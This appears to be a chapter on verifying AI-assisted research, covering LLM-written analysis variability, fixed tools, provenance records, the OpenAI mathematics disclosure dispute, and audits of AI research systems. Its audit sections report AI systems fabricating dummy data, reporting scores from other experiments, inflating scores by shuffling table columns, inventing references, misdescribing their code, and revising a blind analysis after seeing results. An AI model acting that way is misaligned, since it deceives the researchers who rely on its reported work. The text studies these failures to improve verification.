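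Changing the software environment can affect results much more than rounding does. In 2019, version 3.6.0 of the statistics language R changed how R draws random samples. A script that sets a seed (the starting number for a random-number generator) and then picks 100 patients will generally pick different patients in R 3.5 and R 3.6, even with the same seed. A container prevents this by packaging a program with the exact versions of its libraries. Small rounding differences can remain because the container may run on different processors.

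### Same prompt, different code

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, measured how much an analysis varies when a language model writes it afresh. They gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google the same task, for a total of 480 attempts. The data were 3,718 government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick. The task had five steps:

1. Combine 12 yearly files.
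2. Mark which appointments were reappointments.
3. Calculate the reappointment rate for each department and year.
4. Fit a straight line to test whether the rate depends on the number of appointments.
5. Plot the result.

Each model received the instructions either all at once or one step at a time, at four temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. GPT-5-mini ran only at its default temperature because users can't change that setting.

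Most models usually finished when they wrote one program for the whole task. They finished less often when they wrote a separate program for each step, because one failed program stopped all the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed all of its single-program runs but none of its step-by-step runs, because its second program always mishandled a file path. GPT-5-mini reached the straight-line fit in 33 of 40 step-by-step runs. No model could read an error message and try again, so a current coding agent would probably finish more often.

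The runs that finished differed mainly in how they prepared the data. For instance, about 1.5% of the records lack an organisation name, and the instructions didn't cover this case. In pandas, a Python library for data analysis, the grouping command drops rows with a blank key unless the programmer overrides this, while the command for finding duplicates treats two blanks as equal. Two programs can therefore follow the same instructions and keep different records.

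The slope of the fitted line was positive in some runs and negative in others. But most runs led to the same conclusion a human analyst had reached, that there was no clear relationship, because the slope was small compared with its uncertainty. None of the step-by-step runs found a slope more than twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for significance. A few of the single-program runs produced values that could have led a researcher to report a significant relationship, and someone who ran the task only once could have got one of these.

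Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs identical. One reason is that companies that run language models process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded result. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the program may then differ.

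Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis many times, with models from at least two providers, and looking at the spread of results. This is a good way to find ambiguous instructions, but it doesn't show which reading is right. When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were nearly always lower, so averaging the runs would not have cancelled the differences. Repeated runs also give a researcher more results to choose from, so the researcher should report all of them.

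### Letting the model choose the tool but not write it

Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, propose a method called typed mediation, in which the language model doesn't write any analysis code. It works as follows:

1. A developer interviews a researcher about how they do an analysis, codes the procedure as a fixed tool, and corrects it until the researcher is satisfied with its results on real data.
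2. The developer writes a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's parameters with their names, types and allowed values.
3. A user describes a task in plain language, and the model chooses a tool and fills in the parameters.
4. The software compares this request with the schema and rejects it if anything doesn't match.
5. The tool analyses the data and returns the result, which the model passes on to the user.

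One tool measures the spacing of patterns in electron-microscope images. It requires the image's identifier and a magnification parameter named `mag_label`. If the model calls this parameter `magnification` instead, the schema rejects the request before any code runs.

The method can be written as

R = T(D, x)

where D is the dataset, x is the set of parameters, T is the tool and R is the result. Two runs with the same D and x should give the same R, whichever model made the request. A model that writes its own code is in effect creating a new T every time.

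Variation can still enter in several places:

- *The parameters.* The model reads the magnification from a label on the image. If it reads ×40,000 as ×4,000, the request still fits the schema, and the spacing comes out ten times too large.
- *The data.* The user may export the file with different settings, or the model may select the wrong file.
- *The tool.* Its results may change when someone updates the code or a library, or when the order of additions changes.
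- *The summary.* The model may misreport the result, so a checker should read the number from the tool's output file.

### The photoluminescence test

Adamidis and colleagues tested their system, FORTHought, on photoluminescence, the light a material gives off after a laser excites it. The task was to measure how the brightness *I* grows with the laser power *P*, using the formula *I* = *aP<sup>b</sup>*. Ten times the power gives ten times the brightness if *b* is 1, but only about eight times if *b* is 0.9.

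They gave the same data file and the same plain-language request to FORTHought and three commercial models, and ran each four times.

| | FORTHought | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with valid output | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Exponent *b* | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | about 0.24, from invalid fits |
| Largest disagreement in brightness between runs | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | not applicable |
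| Average time per run | 34 seconds | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 changed its method between runs. It found one peak in the spectrum in the first run and two in the others, and it subtracted the background light in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed a necessary unit conversion in every run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always found one peak, but usually the wrong one. Its values of *b* still differed from FORTHought's by no more than the fit's uncertainty of 0.027, so a checker that compared only *b* could have passed all four runs. A better checker would also compare the peak's position.

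Even FORTHought's results were not all identical. Two of its four output files matched byte for byte, but a third differed in the fifth decimal place of one coefficient, which Adamidis and colleagues attribute to floating-point arithmetic. Comparing file hashes would have flagged this difference, but comparing the numbers within a tolerance would not.

This was a small test of one task, and the researchers were evaluating their own system. With only four runs, a system that chose the wrong parameters in one run out of ten would still get every run right about two-thirds of the time. The comparison also favoured FORTHought, because its tool contained the researcher's detailed procedure while the commercial models received only a general request. Giving the commercial models the same details in the prompt would have shown how much of the improvement came from the tool rather than the instructions.

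### What a fixed tool costs

A deterministic tool repeats its developers' mistakes in every run. When the developers interviewed the researcher who owned the photoluminescence procedure, seven of her thirty answers contradicted their first version of the tool. Among other things, it used the wrong formula for the shape of a peak and measured brightness by the peak's area instead of its height. Without the interview, these mistakes would have stayed in the tool, and the perfect agreement between runs might have made its results look trustworthy.

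Most of the work therefore goes into testing the tool with the researcher. The interviews took at most three half-hour sessions per tool, and writing the first version took about an hour. For a routine task, the tool can soon save more time than it took to build. The photoluminescence analysis used to take about two weeks by hand and now takes minutes, and its exponent is within 0.02 of the researcher's manual result.

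A fixed tool also can't handle a case nobody foresaw. If a new material emits light at two wavelengths and the tool was built to fit one peak, it may return a precise but meaningless number. The tool should test whether its assumptions hold and stop with an error if they don't. The model then needs instructions for what to do next. Adamidis and colleagues warn that without them, it will look for another way to finish the task and may produce a plausible wrong answer. They recommend typed mediation for settled procedures and see less benefit in exploratory work, where the researcher hasn't yet chosen a method.

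### Fixing the order of steps but not the code

A workflow manager is a program that runs the steps of an analysis in the right order. In Snakemake, a popular one, the user writes a rule for each step, naming its input files, output files and script. Snakemake then works out which steps depend on which.

In *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents*, Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues (2025) used Snakemake to fix the order of steps in a study of Higgs bosons that decay into two photons. AI agents wrote the code for each step and could revise it after an error. In 219 trials of each stage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agents succeeded 58% of the time at preparing the data, 88% at separating signal from background, and 74% at sorting the events into categories. If failures at different stages were independent, all three would succeed in about 38% of attempts. The outputs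 varied even though the researchers set the temperature to zero.

In 23 of the 175 failures, the agents made up dummy data. A workflow manager normally checks that a step has produced its output file, not that the contents make sense, so it could pass a file of dummy data to the next step. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues could compare the outputs with reference solutions, which a new analysis doesn't have.

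A simpler way to get repeatable results is to let the AI write each script once, test it, freeze it, and have the workflow manager run the frozen version from then on. In the photoluminescence test, anyone who had saved one of GPT-5.5's programs could have rerun it and got the same numbers, apart from rounding, but would still have needed a specialist to judge whether its method was right.

### What the provenance record must hold

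A provenance record lets someone else find out why a rerun gives a different number. It should contain at least the following:

| Item | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data hashes | a hash of every input file | someone corrects a row, and nobody knows which version produced the result |
| Code version | the exact version of the analysis code and the checker | a later bug fix changes the result |
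| Environment | versions of the language and libraries, processor type, number of cores used | the same seed selects different patients |
| Seeds | the seed for every random step | nobody can redraw the same sample |
| Parameters | every setting, including defaults | a library update changes a default |
| Model version | the dated name of the model, its temperature and other settings | the provider replaces the model under the same name |
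| Prompts | all instructions, files and tool descriptions that the model received | nobody can tell which choices a person made |
| All attempts | every candidate with its time and verdict, including crashes and abandoned runs | nobody can judge how much luck the search had |

The record should also include the model's replies, because running the same prompt again may produce different ones. Another team can then rerun every step that used those replies without calling the model. The program that runs the loop should write the record, since the proposer might leave something out.

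Gendreau-Distler and colleagues logged every model input and output, and the result of running the code, which covers much of this list. However, one of their example logs identifies the model only as `claude-sonnet:latest`. That label points to a different model after each update, so logs should include the dated name.

Some data, such as medical records, can't be published, but publishing a hash of the data file lets researchers with access confirm that they have the same file. The hash changes if someone saves the same numbers in a different format, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the data are different.

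### Does the search have to be repeatable?

An exact certificate can be checked without the search log. For example, anyone can check all the pairs in the 604-sphere arrangement without any record of how AI agents found it. The same is true of a complete Lean proof, provided that somebody has confirmed what the formal statement means.

To judge a statistical claim, however, readers need either the number of patterns tried or a test on held-out data. The search still doesn't have to be repeatable, because a second search that proposed different patterns wouldn't change how many the first one tried. The log of the first search has to be complete, though, because a rerun can't replace it.

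Readers also need the log to check claims about the search itself. A proof is enough to show that a theorem is true, but to check that an AI system proved it from one prompt without human help, readers need the prompt and the record of what happened next.

### The dispute over disclosing how AI found a proof

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argued in his blog post *A Modest Proposal* that mathematicians should adopt a standard from experimental science. He wants anyone who uses AI agents to get a result to explain in detail how they used them, even if the proof is formalised. His main reason is that other researchers could then learn the methods and improve on them. He doesn't base his case on reproducibility, since mathematicians can check the proof directly. He adds that disclosure would help settle who had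 an idea first, and would let journals treat a result that came from typing "solve problem X" differently from one that needed human insight.

Who came first was already in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the problem for a year with help from AI agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Woit quotes OpenAI as saying that it began its effort after hearing a rumour that it later realised was related to Alpöge. Checking the proof can't resolve this dispute, but dated prompts might help. Woit concedes that priority will still be hard to establish, because a model may have picked up ideas from its training data.

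Other mathematicians have made similar requests. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. AGMAI is an unpaid advisory group of nine academics that formed after OpenAI approached some of them. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) goes further, asking AI companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks companies that release many results at once to explain how they chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty their models failed to solve.

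When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts in October, it met some of these requests by publishing summaries of the reasoning, estimates of the computing used, and the number of problems attempted. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI withheld the prompts and the specific computing time for each problem. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that such claims should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

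Publishing the prompts would show whether a prompt contained only the problem or also an outline of the proof. Outsiders still couldn't repeat the search, because they can't use the model, but they can find a mistake in a proof without the prompts or the model. Infobae reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within two days, after experts found a significant error.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calls a list of solutions without the failures "a numerator without a denominator". IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, which provides a rough denominator. The company published the results it judged significant enough, and these fall into 372 groups of related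 papers.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives an unreliable success rate of about 9%, because one group may answer several problems and OpenAI may have left out correct solutions it considered minor. Some of the questions were so specialised that some mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself, and OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked. A success rate on questions a model chose would be weak evidence of how it would do on questions mathematicians chose. To calculate a meaningful rate, outsiders would need the full list of problems, who or what proposed each one, and the outcome of every attempt.

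## Independent verification by outsiders

Once a team has published its data, code and provenance record, outsiders can check the result. They can rerun the original code, repeat the study from scratch, or do something in between. The less they reuse, the more kinds of error they can find, but the longer the check takes.

| What the outsider does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
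| Reruns the authors' code in the authors' set-up | reported numbers that the code doesn't produce | any mistake in the code |
| Runs the same code on another computer | missing files, unrecorded settings, results that depend on the hardware | any mistake in the code |
| Writes new code from the published description | bugs in the original code, steps that the description omits | flaws in the method or the data |
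| Answers the question by another method, using the same data | conclusions that depend on one choice of method | flaws in the data |
| Collects new data | chance patterns, faulty or invented data, effects limited to the first sample | biases that both studies share |

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth is sharply lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a graduate student replicating the work traced this result to a spreadsheet error, the exclusion of some available data and an unusual way of weighting the observations. Recalculating the original spreadsheet would not have exposed these problems, because it would have given the same answer on any computer.

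The rows aren't a strict ranking, because a team that collects new data but analyses them with the original code will repeat any bug in that code. Some social scientists call reproducibility "verifiability", so a "verified" result may have passed only the easiest test in the table.

### A certificate that anyone can check

*New Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* (Lin, 2026) sets a good example for publishing an exact result. It reports larger kissing arrangements in seven dimensions, the largest with 768,916 spheres. The paper proves some general facts about how the arrangements are built, which leave only a few conditions for code to check. Readers don't have to trust that argument, because a separate brute-force program checks the arrangements without using it. The program builds the centre of every sphere as a list of whole numbers and applies the exact test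 to every pair, from 62 billion pairs in dimension 32 to 296 billion in dimension 39. All the checks together take about five minutes on a 15-core laptop.

A public archive holds the data, the programs, and the scripts that run every check, and the paper lists hashes of the main files. For dimension 38, Lin also used another group's verifier, after extending it to handle more spheres.

The brute-force program is separate from the search code, but the same AI assistant, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote both and drafted the paper. Lin correctly argues that the bounds don't depend on trusting the assistant, because anyone can check the files with their own program, but someone still has to do that check.

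Integer overflow would be a good place for an outsider to start. Some vectors in dimension 38 have entries around 10<sup>17</sup>, and products of such numbers don't fit into ordinary 64-bit integers. In many programming languages the result then wraps round and can become negative, and the kissing test passes any pair with a negative inner product. Lin's program uses 128-bit integers for pairs that include one of these vectors. An outsider could retest those pairs in Python, whose integers have no size limit, but there are about 1.2 billion of them, so the test would take hours instead of minutes.

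### ScientistOne's audit of 75 papers

Most papers cite earlier work, report measurements and describe a method, and any of these can be wrong while the others are right. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) present an AI system that does research and writes papers, together with an audit for papers by any such system. They audited 75 papers. Five systems, including their own, each wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as reducing the cost of moving data across cloud networks.

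| Check | Done by fixed code | Done by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score verification | reruns the submitted program and compares its score with the reported one | finds the reported score in the paper |
| Specification violation | counts the votes | reads the program for cheating, such as stored answers |
| Reference verification | looks up each reference in scholarly databases | decides whether a near match is the same work |
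| Method–code alignment | counts the votes | judges whether the paper describes the algorithm in the program |

Two scores match if they differ by at most 1% or three standard deviations of the evaluator's own variation, whichever is larger. People confirmed every failure the first three checks reported, and a sample of the verdicts on methods and code. Confirming reported failures removes false alarms but doesn't find failures the checks missed.

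| System | Scores that matched | Papers whose code broke the rules | References that don't exist | Descriptions that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 (Sakana AI) | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
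| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score includes running time, which varies with the hardware.

Rerunning the code was enough to expose several of the failures. One paper by AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39, but the submitted program scored 22.79. The model that wrote the paper had taken the higher figure from a different experiment. Other failures appeared only when the program ran somewhere else. Another AI Scientist-v2 program tuned itself only if an environment variable had the right value, and without that value its score fell from 26.26 to 22.34. Five of AutoResearchClaw's 15 programs needed helper files that were missing from the submission.

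DeepScientist's papers show that a matching score is weak evidence that the rest of a paper is accurate. Its scores matched in 11 of 12 papers, but two-thirds of its papers described their algorithm incorrectly and a fifth of its references didn't exist.

The verdicts that rest on a language model are less consistent. In two papers, one by AI-Researcher and one by DeepScientist, the program moved values between the columns of a table to inflate its score. The judges ruled against AI-Researcher's, but only two of five voted against DeepScientist's, so it passed. Fixed code could have caught both by checking that every column still held its original values.

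Meng and colleagues audited their own system, and they designed both the system and the audit around the same list of failures. They also adapted the four competing systems to the five problems. Their adaptation of AI Scientist-v2 worked poorly. They blame this for most of its rule violations and advise leaving it out of comparisons on rules and on method descriptions. ScientistOne leads the runner-up by only one paper on scores and two on descriptions, which could easily be luck. The difference in invented references is more convincing and has a clear cause. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher relied on the model's memory for references, whereas ScientistOne takes every reference from a database. AI Scientist-v2 also looks its references up, and neither it nor ScientistOne invented any.

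ScientistOne's one misaligned paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing procedure that never called a language model. In *Science One Framework*, Google's summary (Meng and Pfister, 2026) uses the same phrase as an example of what the competing systems did wrong.

None of the four checks tests whether a paper's conclusions follow from its numbers. Meng and colleagues write that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems. But in their results table, three of the five systems did worse than the experts on the cloud problem, with costs of 627, 690 and 734 against the experts' 626. Readers can find this error without running any code.

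### Right number, wrong method

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, examined 188 projects by an AI research system called AutoSOTA, each of which should have come with a report and code. They set aside 92, mostly because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. Of the other 96, only 33 reproduced their reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the report and the code disagreed, which a check that only reran the code would have missed.

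Across the 96 projects, the most common fault was code that implemented a substantially different method from the one reported (10 cases), followed by test data or answers leaking into training (7 cases). Three of the researchers confirmed or rejected each possible fault that language models suggested, and also inspected the projects where the models had suggested none.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether an automated auditor, ReAgent, would reach the same verdicts. Its language-model agents compare the report with the code in one stage and run the experiments in the other, so its verdicts depend less on fixed code than ScientistOne's score check does. ReAgent caught seven of the eight projects that had the right numbers but the wrong method. But the published percentages imply that, across all 96 projects, it flagged 39 for a mismatch between report and code, including 16 false alarms,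 and missed five of the 28 real mismatches. An earlier auditing method that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison flagged 94 of the 96.

With error rates like these, an audit that reports a mistake needs checking as much as the paper does. If the auditors publish neither their code nor their data, outsiders can't tell whether the mistake is in the paper or in the audit.

An audit should also distinguish between a result that fails and one that nobody can test. One project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent could run only the last part of the experiment and recorded the case as "blocked" instead of "mismatched".

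### AI reanalysis of human research

The same methods can check papers that people wrote. In June 2026, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 reanalyse 180 studies from psychology, economics and political science (*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*). For each study, the model received the paper, a dataset and a short statement of the main claim, but not the original code. It wrote and ran its own analysis five times. The researchers converted the results to Cohen's *d*, which for two groups is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. For 82 of the studies, they could also compare the model's results with reanalyses by people.

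| Agreement with the original study | AI, 169 studies | AI, 82 studies | People, same 82 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 24% | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 50% | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 80% | 95% | 83% |

The model produced no usable effect size for the remaining 11 studies.

The 24% figure mixes reproducibility with replication, because Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a later replication where the original data were unavailable. Agreement was higher when the model had the original data. Researchers can also test the same claim in several reasonable ways and get different effect sizes, so the figure doesn't mean that 76% of the original studies are wrong.

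The model doesn't seem to have relied much on the published methods. It came within 0.05 of the original effect in 24% of studies when it received papers without their methods sections, and in 22% when it received only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that it chose an analysis mainly based on the claim and the structure of the data. If so, the study was more a test of whether another reasonable analysis gives the same answer than of whether the published description is complete enough to follow.

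The comparison with human analysts is also imprecise, because they were free to choose their own approach, while the model may have followed the paper more closely. The original studies date from 2009 to 2018, so the model's training data may have included text about them, although a test for memorization suggested this made little difference.

The researchers reviewed the 20 of 6,300 runs with an effect size beyond 10, which is implausibly large in these fields. In nine of them, the model had labelled the result of one statistical test as that of another, which produced Cohen's *d* values of about 40,000. A limit this wide wouldn't catch an effect that was twice its correct size.

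Kubota and colleagues tested a system that shows the model the published answer. They used a 1996 sociology paper by Bethany Bryson, which draws on a public survey to study the kinds of music Americans dislike. GPT-5.2 writes code to reproduce a table, then scores the output against the published version from 0 to 100. The system feeds the differences back for another attempt until the score reaches 95 or the attempts run out. After 100 attempts at each of the three tables, the best scores were 74, 63 and 85. The paper's one figure reached 95 on the 24th attempt.

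A language model assigned these scores, although fixed code could compare two tables of numbers more reliably. In one part of the first table, the new analysis included 758 people instead of 787 and estimated the effect of education as −0.332 instead of −0.322. In another part, two small effects had the opposite sign. A list of these differences would be more useful to readers than a score of 74.

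The feedback also weakens the evidence. A system that keeps revising its code to match the published numbers may eventually find an analysis that produces them, even if it isn't the one in the paper. Two of the co-authors spent about 45 hours reproducing the tables and figure by hand and noticed the same risk in their own work. Bryson's paper doesn't fully explain how it identified Hispanic respondents, so they could have picked whichever definition gave the closest match. Overall, their results were about as close to the original as those from the system, which cost about $55 to run.

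A team can reproduce a result without spotting any mistakes in it. Kubota and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which AI-led teams were much worse than human teams at finding errors in code and data.

### Known and new measurements in particle physics

Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 archived data, general guidance on how physicists carry out an analysis, and short requests for measurements. The agents planned each analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a report. Five of the six analyses used data from ALEPH, a detector at CERN's former Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP), and one used data from CMS.

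The outputs went through several kinds of check:

- Other agents reviewed each stage. One also ran programmed tests, such as whether any event count was negative, and the agent that settled disagreements could not downgrade its most serious warnings.
- The agents developed each analysis blind. They then analysed 10% of the hidden data, and a person had to approve the method before they could use the rest.
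- The researchers compared nine measured values with published ones.
- For the CMS analysis, an independent program repeated the final statistical fit.

Eight of the nine values agreed with the published ones to within twice the combined uncertainty. The exception was the width of the Z boson, which was too low by 3.4 times the uncertainty. The agents' report attributes this to an imperfect correction for events lost during selection.

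Agreement with a published value means little when the uncertainty is large. The CMS analysis measured how often Higgs bosons decay into pairs of tau particles, relative to the standard theory's prediction. The agents' result of 1.20 ± 1.13 agrees with the published value of 1.01 ± 0.41, but it is also only about one standard error from zero, which would mean no such decays. The independent fit matched the agents' fit point by point, which is good evidence that the fit was right but doesn't test how the agents selected the events.

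The agents also changed this analysis after seeing the result. Their first fit to the full data gave 0.34 ± 1.20. They then replaced an assumption about one source of background with a measurement they had already made but not used, which moved the result to 1.20. The change may well have improved the analysis, but in a blind analysis researchers are supposed to make such choices before they see the result.

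One of the ALEPH analyses measured the Lund jet plane, a map of the angles and momenta at which particles split off inside a jet. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had measured it in electron–positron collisions before. Comparing a result with a published value tests the whole analysis at once and can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for. Without a published value, outsiders have to test the event selection, the detector corrections and the uncertainties separately. This is harder with the ALEPH archive because only one set of simulated events includes the full detector, so the agents couldn't repeat their main correction with a different simulation.

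The automated review did catch one serious overstatement, a claim that the data ruled out the standard simulations of jets. Moreno and colleagues call the result a candidate that others should verify independently. Another group could test it strongly by writing its own code and measuring the same quantity with data from DELPHI, a different detector at LEP. If the two measurements agreed, a fault in the ALEPH data or the agents' code would be much less likely.

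A known measurement is easier to check, but the agent may already have seen the answer. Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, had an agent repeat a published simulation study for a proposed collider in China. They told it not to use the published values, but nothing prevented it from seeing them, and the agent's first task was to reconstruct the method from local copies of the paper and its source files.

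Gao and colleagues fixed the analysis before making the formal comparison and changed nothing afterwards. All four results came within 2% of the published ones, e.g. 2.774 instead of 2.823. Each sample of events contains the next, so the results aren't four separate confirmations. The published values could still have influenced earlier choices about the analysis, and the researchers acknowledge this and don't call the study blind. Deleting the results from the agent's copy of the paper and blocking its web access would have made the test stronger. Changing the true value, as Novák and colleagues did in their benchmark, would be stronger still.

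### Questions to ask when a result is called verified

1. What did the check cover: an object, a number, the description of a method or a conclusion?
2. Did the checkers rerun the original code, write their own, use another method or collect new data?
3. Which parts of the verdict came from fixed code, and which from a language model or a person?
4. Who wrote the checker, and do they have a stake in the result? Did the same AI model also write the code under test?
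5. Could the proposer or the checkers see the expected answer?
6. How many attempts did it take, and did anyone change the analysis after seeing the result?
7. How often does the check pass wrong results and reject right ones, and how does it count cases that it couldn't run?
8. Are the data and code public, including the checkers' own, and has anyone outside the project used them?

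## When a check is hard to specify

Every check described so far depends on a specification, and for some claims nobody can write a complete one. The remedy depends on the cause, such as a vague method or a missing measurement.

### Methods that leave choices open

In 2022, the astronomer Hans-Walter Rix and colleagues described a population of old stars that typically extends about 2.7 kiloparsecs from the centre of our galaxy (a kiloparsec, or kpc, is about 3,260 light years). In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026), Wang, Qi and colleagues had AI agents try to reproduce the result from the 2022 paper and public data. Every run found the concentration of stars towards the centre, but the numbers didn't match. For example, the selection rule stated in the 2022 paper produced nearly 30,000 stars, while the original analysis used about 18,000 to 20,000.

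The paper didn't fully specify which stars to include, whether to leave out the region near the plane of the galaxy, or whether to correct a known bias in the distances. Wang and colleagues listed three ways to select the stars and two options for each of the other choices, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the analysis. They fixed all twelve before running any. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kpc, and only one version came close to the published 2.7. A checker coded from any of the other eleven would have rejected the published number, even if the original analysis contained no mistake.

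The one match is weak evidence that Rix and colleagues used that version. If the twelve results were evenly spaced, one would lie within about 0.06 kpc of any value in the range.

The distance correction shows how much a small choice can matter. Astronomers measure a star's distance from its parallax, the shift in its apparent position as the Earth goes round the Sun. The distance in kpc is 1 divided by the parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a parallax of 0.125 puts a star 8 kpc away. Adding 0.02 to the parallax to correct for a bias in the Gaia space telescope's measurements reduces the distance to 6.9 kpc. Rix and colleagues stated this correction in their paper, so part of the problem was the agents' reading: they had read about the correction but didn't recognise that it belonged in the calculation until they saw its effect in the twelve results.

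Wang and colleagues also had agents examine thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature*. In eleven of them, the agents found at least one ambiguity that they had to resolve themselves to get from the public data to the published number. One paper gives the number of simulations in the same test as 330, 1,000 and 200 in different places. A single ambiguity was enough to count against a paper, and some of the listed problems may come from garbled text or from two language models reading a passage differently. Wang and colleagues say the list doesn't show errors in the papers. Their own study is also hard to repeat because the preprint still has blanks for the names of the models and the number of runs.

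### Measures that miss the concept

*Material Discovery Bench*, a leaderboard from the company Discovered Materials, ranks language models by how many new materials for computer chips they discover in a run. GPT-5.6 Sol leads with an average of 4.0, and the other six models average between 1.3 and 3.4. A candidate counts as a discovery if it passes a calculation of its stability and other properties. Another column counts the candidates with a plausible way to make them, and the total for all seven models is one. Even if the calculation were always right, the main count would not measure discovery in the usual sense, because a material that nobody can make is only a prediction. The company says it is trying to make the candidates in its laboratory.

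Measuring research effort raises the same problem. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe an AI system that works on a dataset for up to 12 hours, alternating between data analysis and literature searches. They estimate that one run does about 4.1 months of an expert's work. An average run reads 1,500 papers and carries out 166 analyses. At an assumed 15 minutes per paper and two hours per analysis, that makes 707 hours of expert work, or 4.1 months of 174 hours.

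Code can check this sum, but the sum measures how long a person would take to repeat everything Kosmos did. A specialist might reach the same findings after reading only thirty well-chosen papers. One way to test a measure is to compare it with another measure of the same thing. Scientists who worked with the developers estimated that the findings would have taken them 6.1 months on average, about 50% longer than the sum, but their estimates varied widely. A better test would be to give the same data and question to several teams that hadn't seen Kosmos's results, and time them.

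When a measure only partly captures a concept, the verdict should name the measure. For example, a checker can support the claim "four candidates passed the stability calculation" but not "the model discovered four materials."

### Two causal explanations for one table

Suppose an AI system analyses the records of 800 patients and claims that a drug helps them recover.

| Blood pressure | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
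|---|---|---|
| Normal | 240 of 300 (80%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| High | 40 of 100 (40%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| All patients | 280 of 400 (70%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

Patients who took the drug recovered more often overall, but less often within each blood-pressure group. At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly.

Perhaps doctors gave the drug mainly to patients who already had normal blood pressure and were likely to recover anyway. The fair comparison is then within each row, and the drug does harm. If all 800 patients took it, 60% would recover, compared with 70% if none did.

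The two groups may instead have been alike at the start, and the drug may have helped patients recover by lowering their blood pressure. Comparing patients within a row would then hide the benefit, because it compares only people who ended up with the same blood pressure. In that case, the bottom row is right, and the drug raises recovery from 60% to 70%.

A program can calculate either effect correctly, but no statistical test on this table can show which one to use. The date of the blood-pressure reading would help. If doctors took the reading before they gave the drug, the drug can't have affected it.

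If they took it afterwards, the groups might still have differed in some way nobody recorded. Suppose fit patients are 40 percentage points more likely to recover, with or without the drug. If 65% of the treated patients were fit but only 40% of the untreated patients were, fitness alone would account for the whole 10-point difference (0.25 × 40). A checker can calculate how large an imbalance would be needed to explain the difference, and a doctor can then judge whether it is plausible. A randomised trial would be stronger evidence, because random assignment doesn't depend on fitness.

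A related limit arose when Kosmos analysed data from the brains of cooled mice. It concluded that the cells were recycling nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) rather than making more from scratch. Its estimates for the 15 main substances almost perfectly matched those from a human team's analysis of the same data, so a check of the numbers would have passed. But as Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge, the data contain only the amount of each substance, not the rate at which cells make it. Different rates can produce the same amount, so someone would have to measure the rates to rule out production from scratch.

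### Novelty, importance and explanation

Mitchener and colleagues measured how accurate Kosmos is by having expert scientists label 102 statements from three of its reports as supported or refuted. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited for each statement. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

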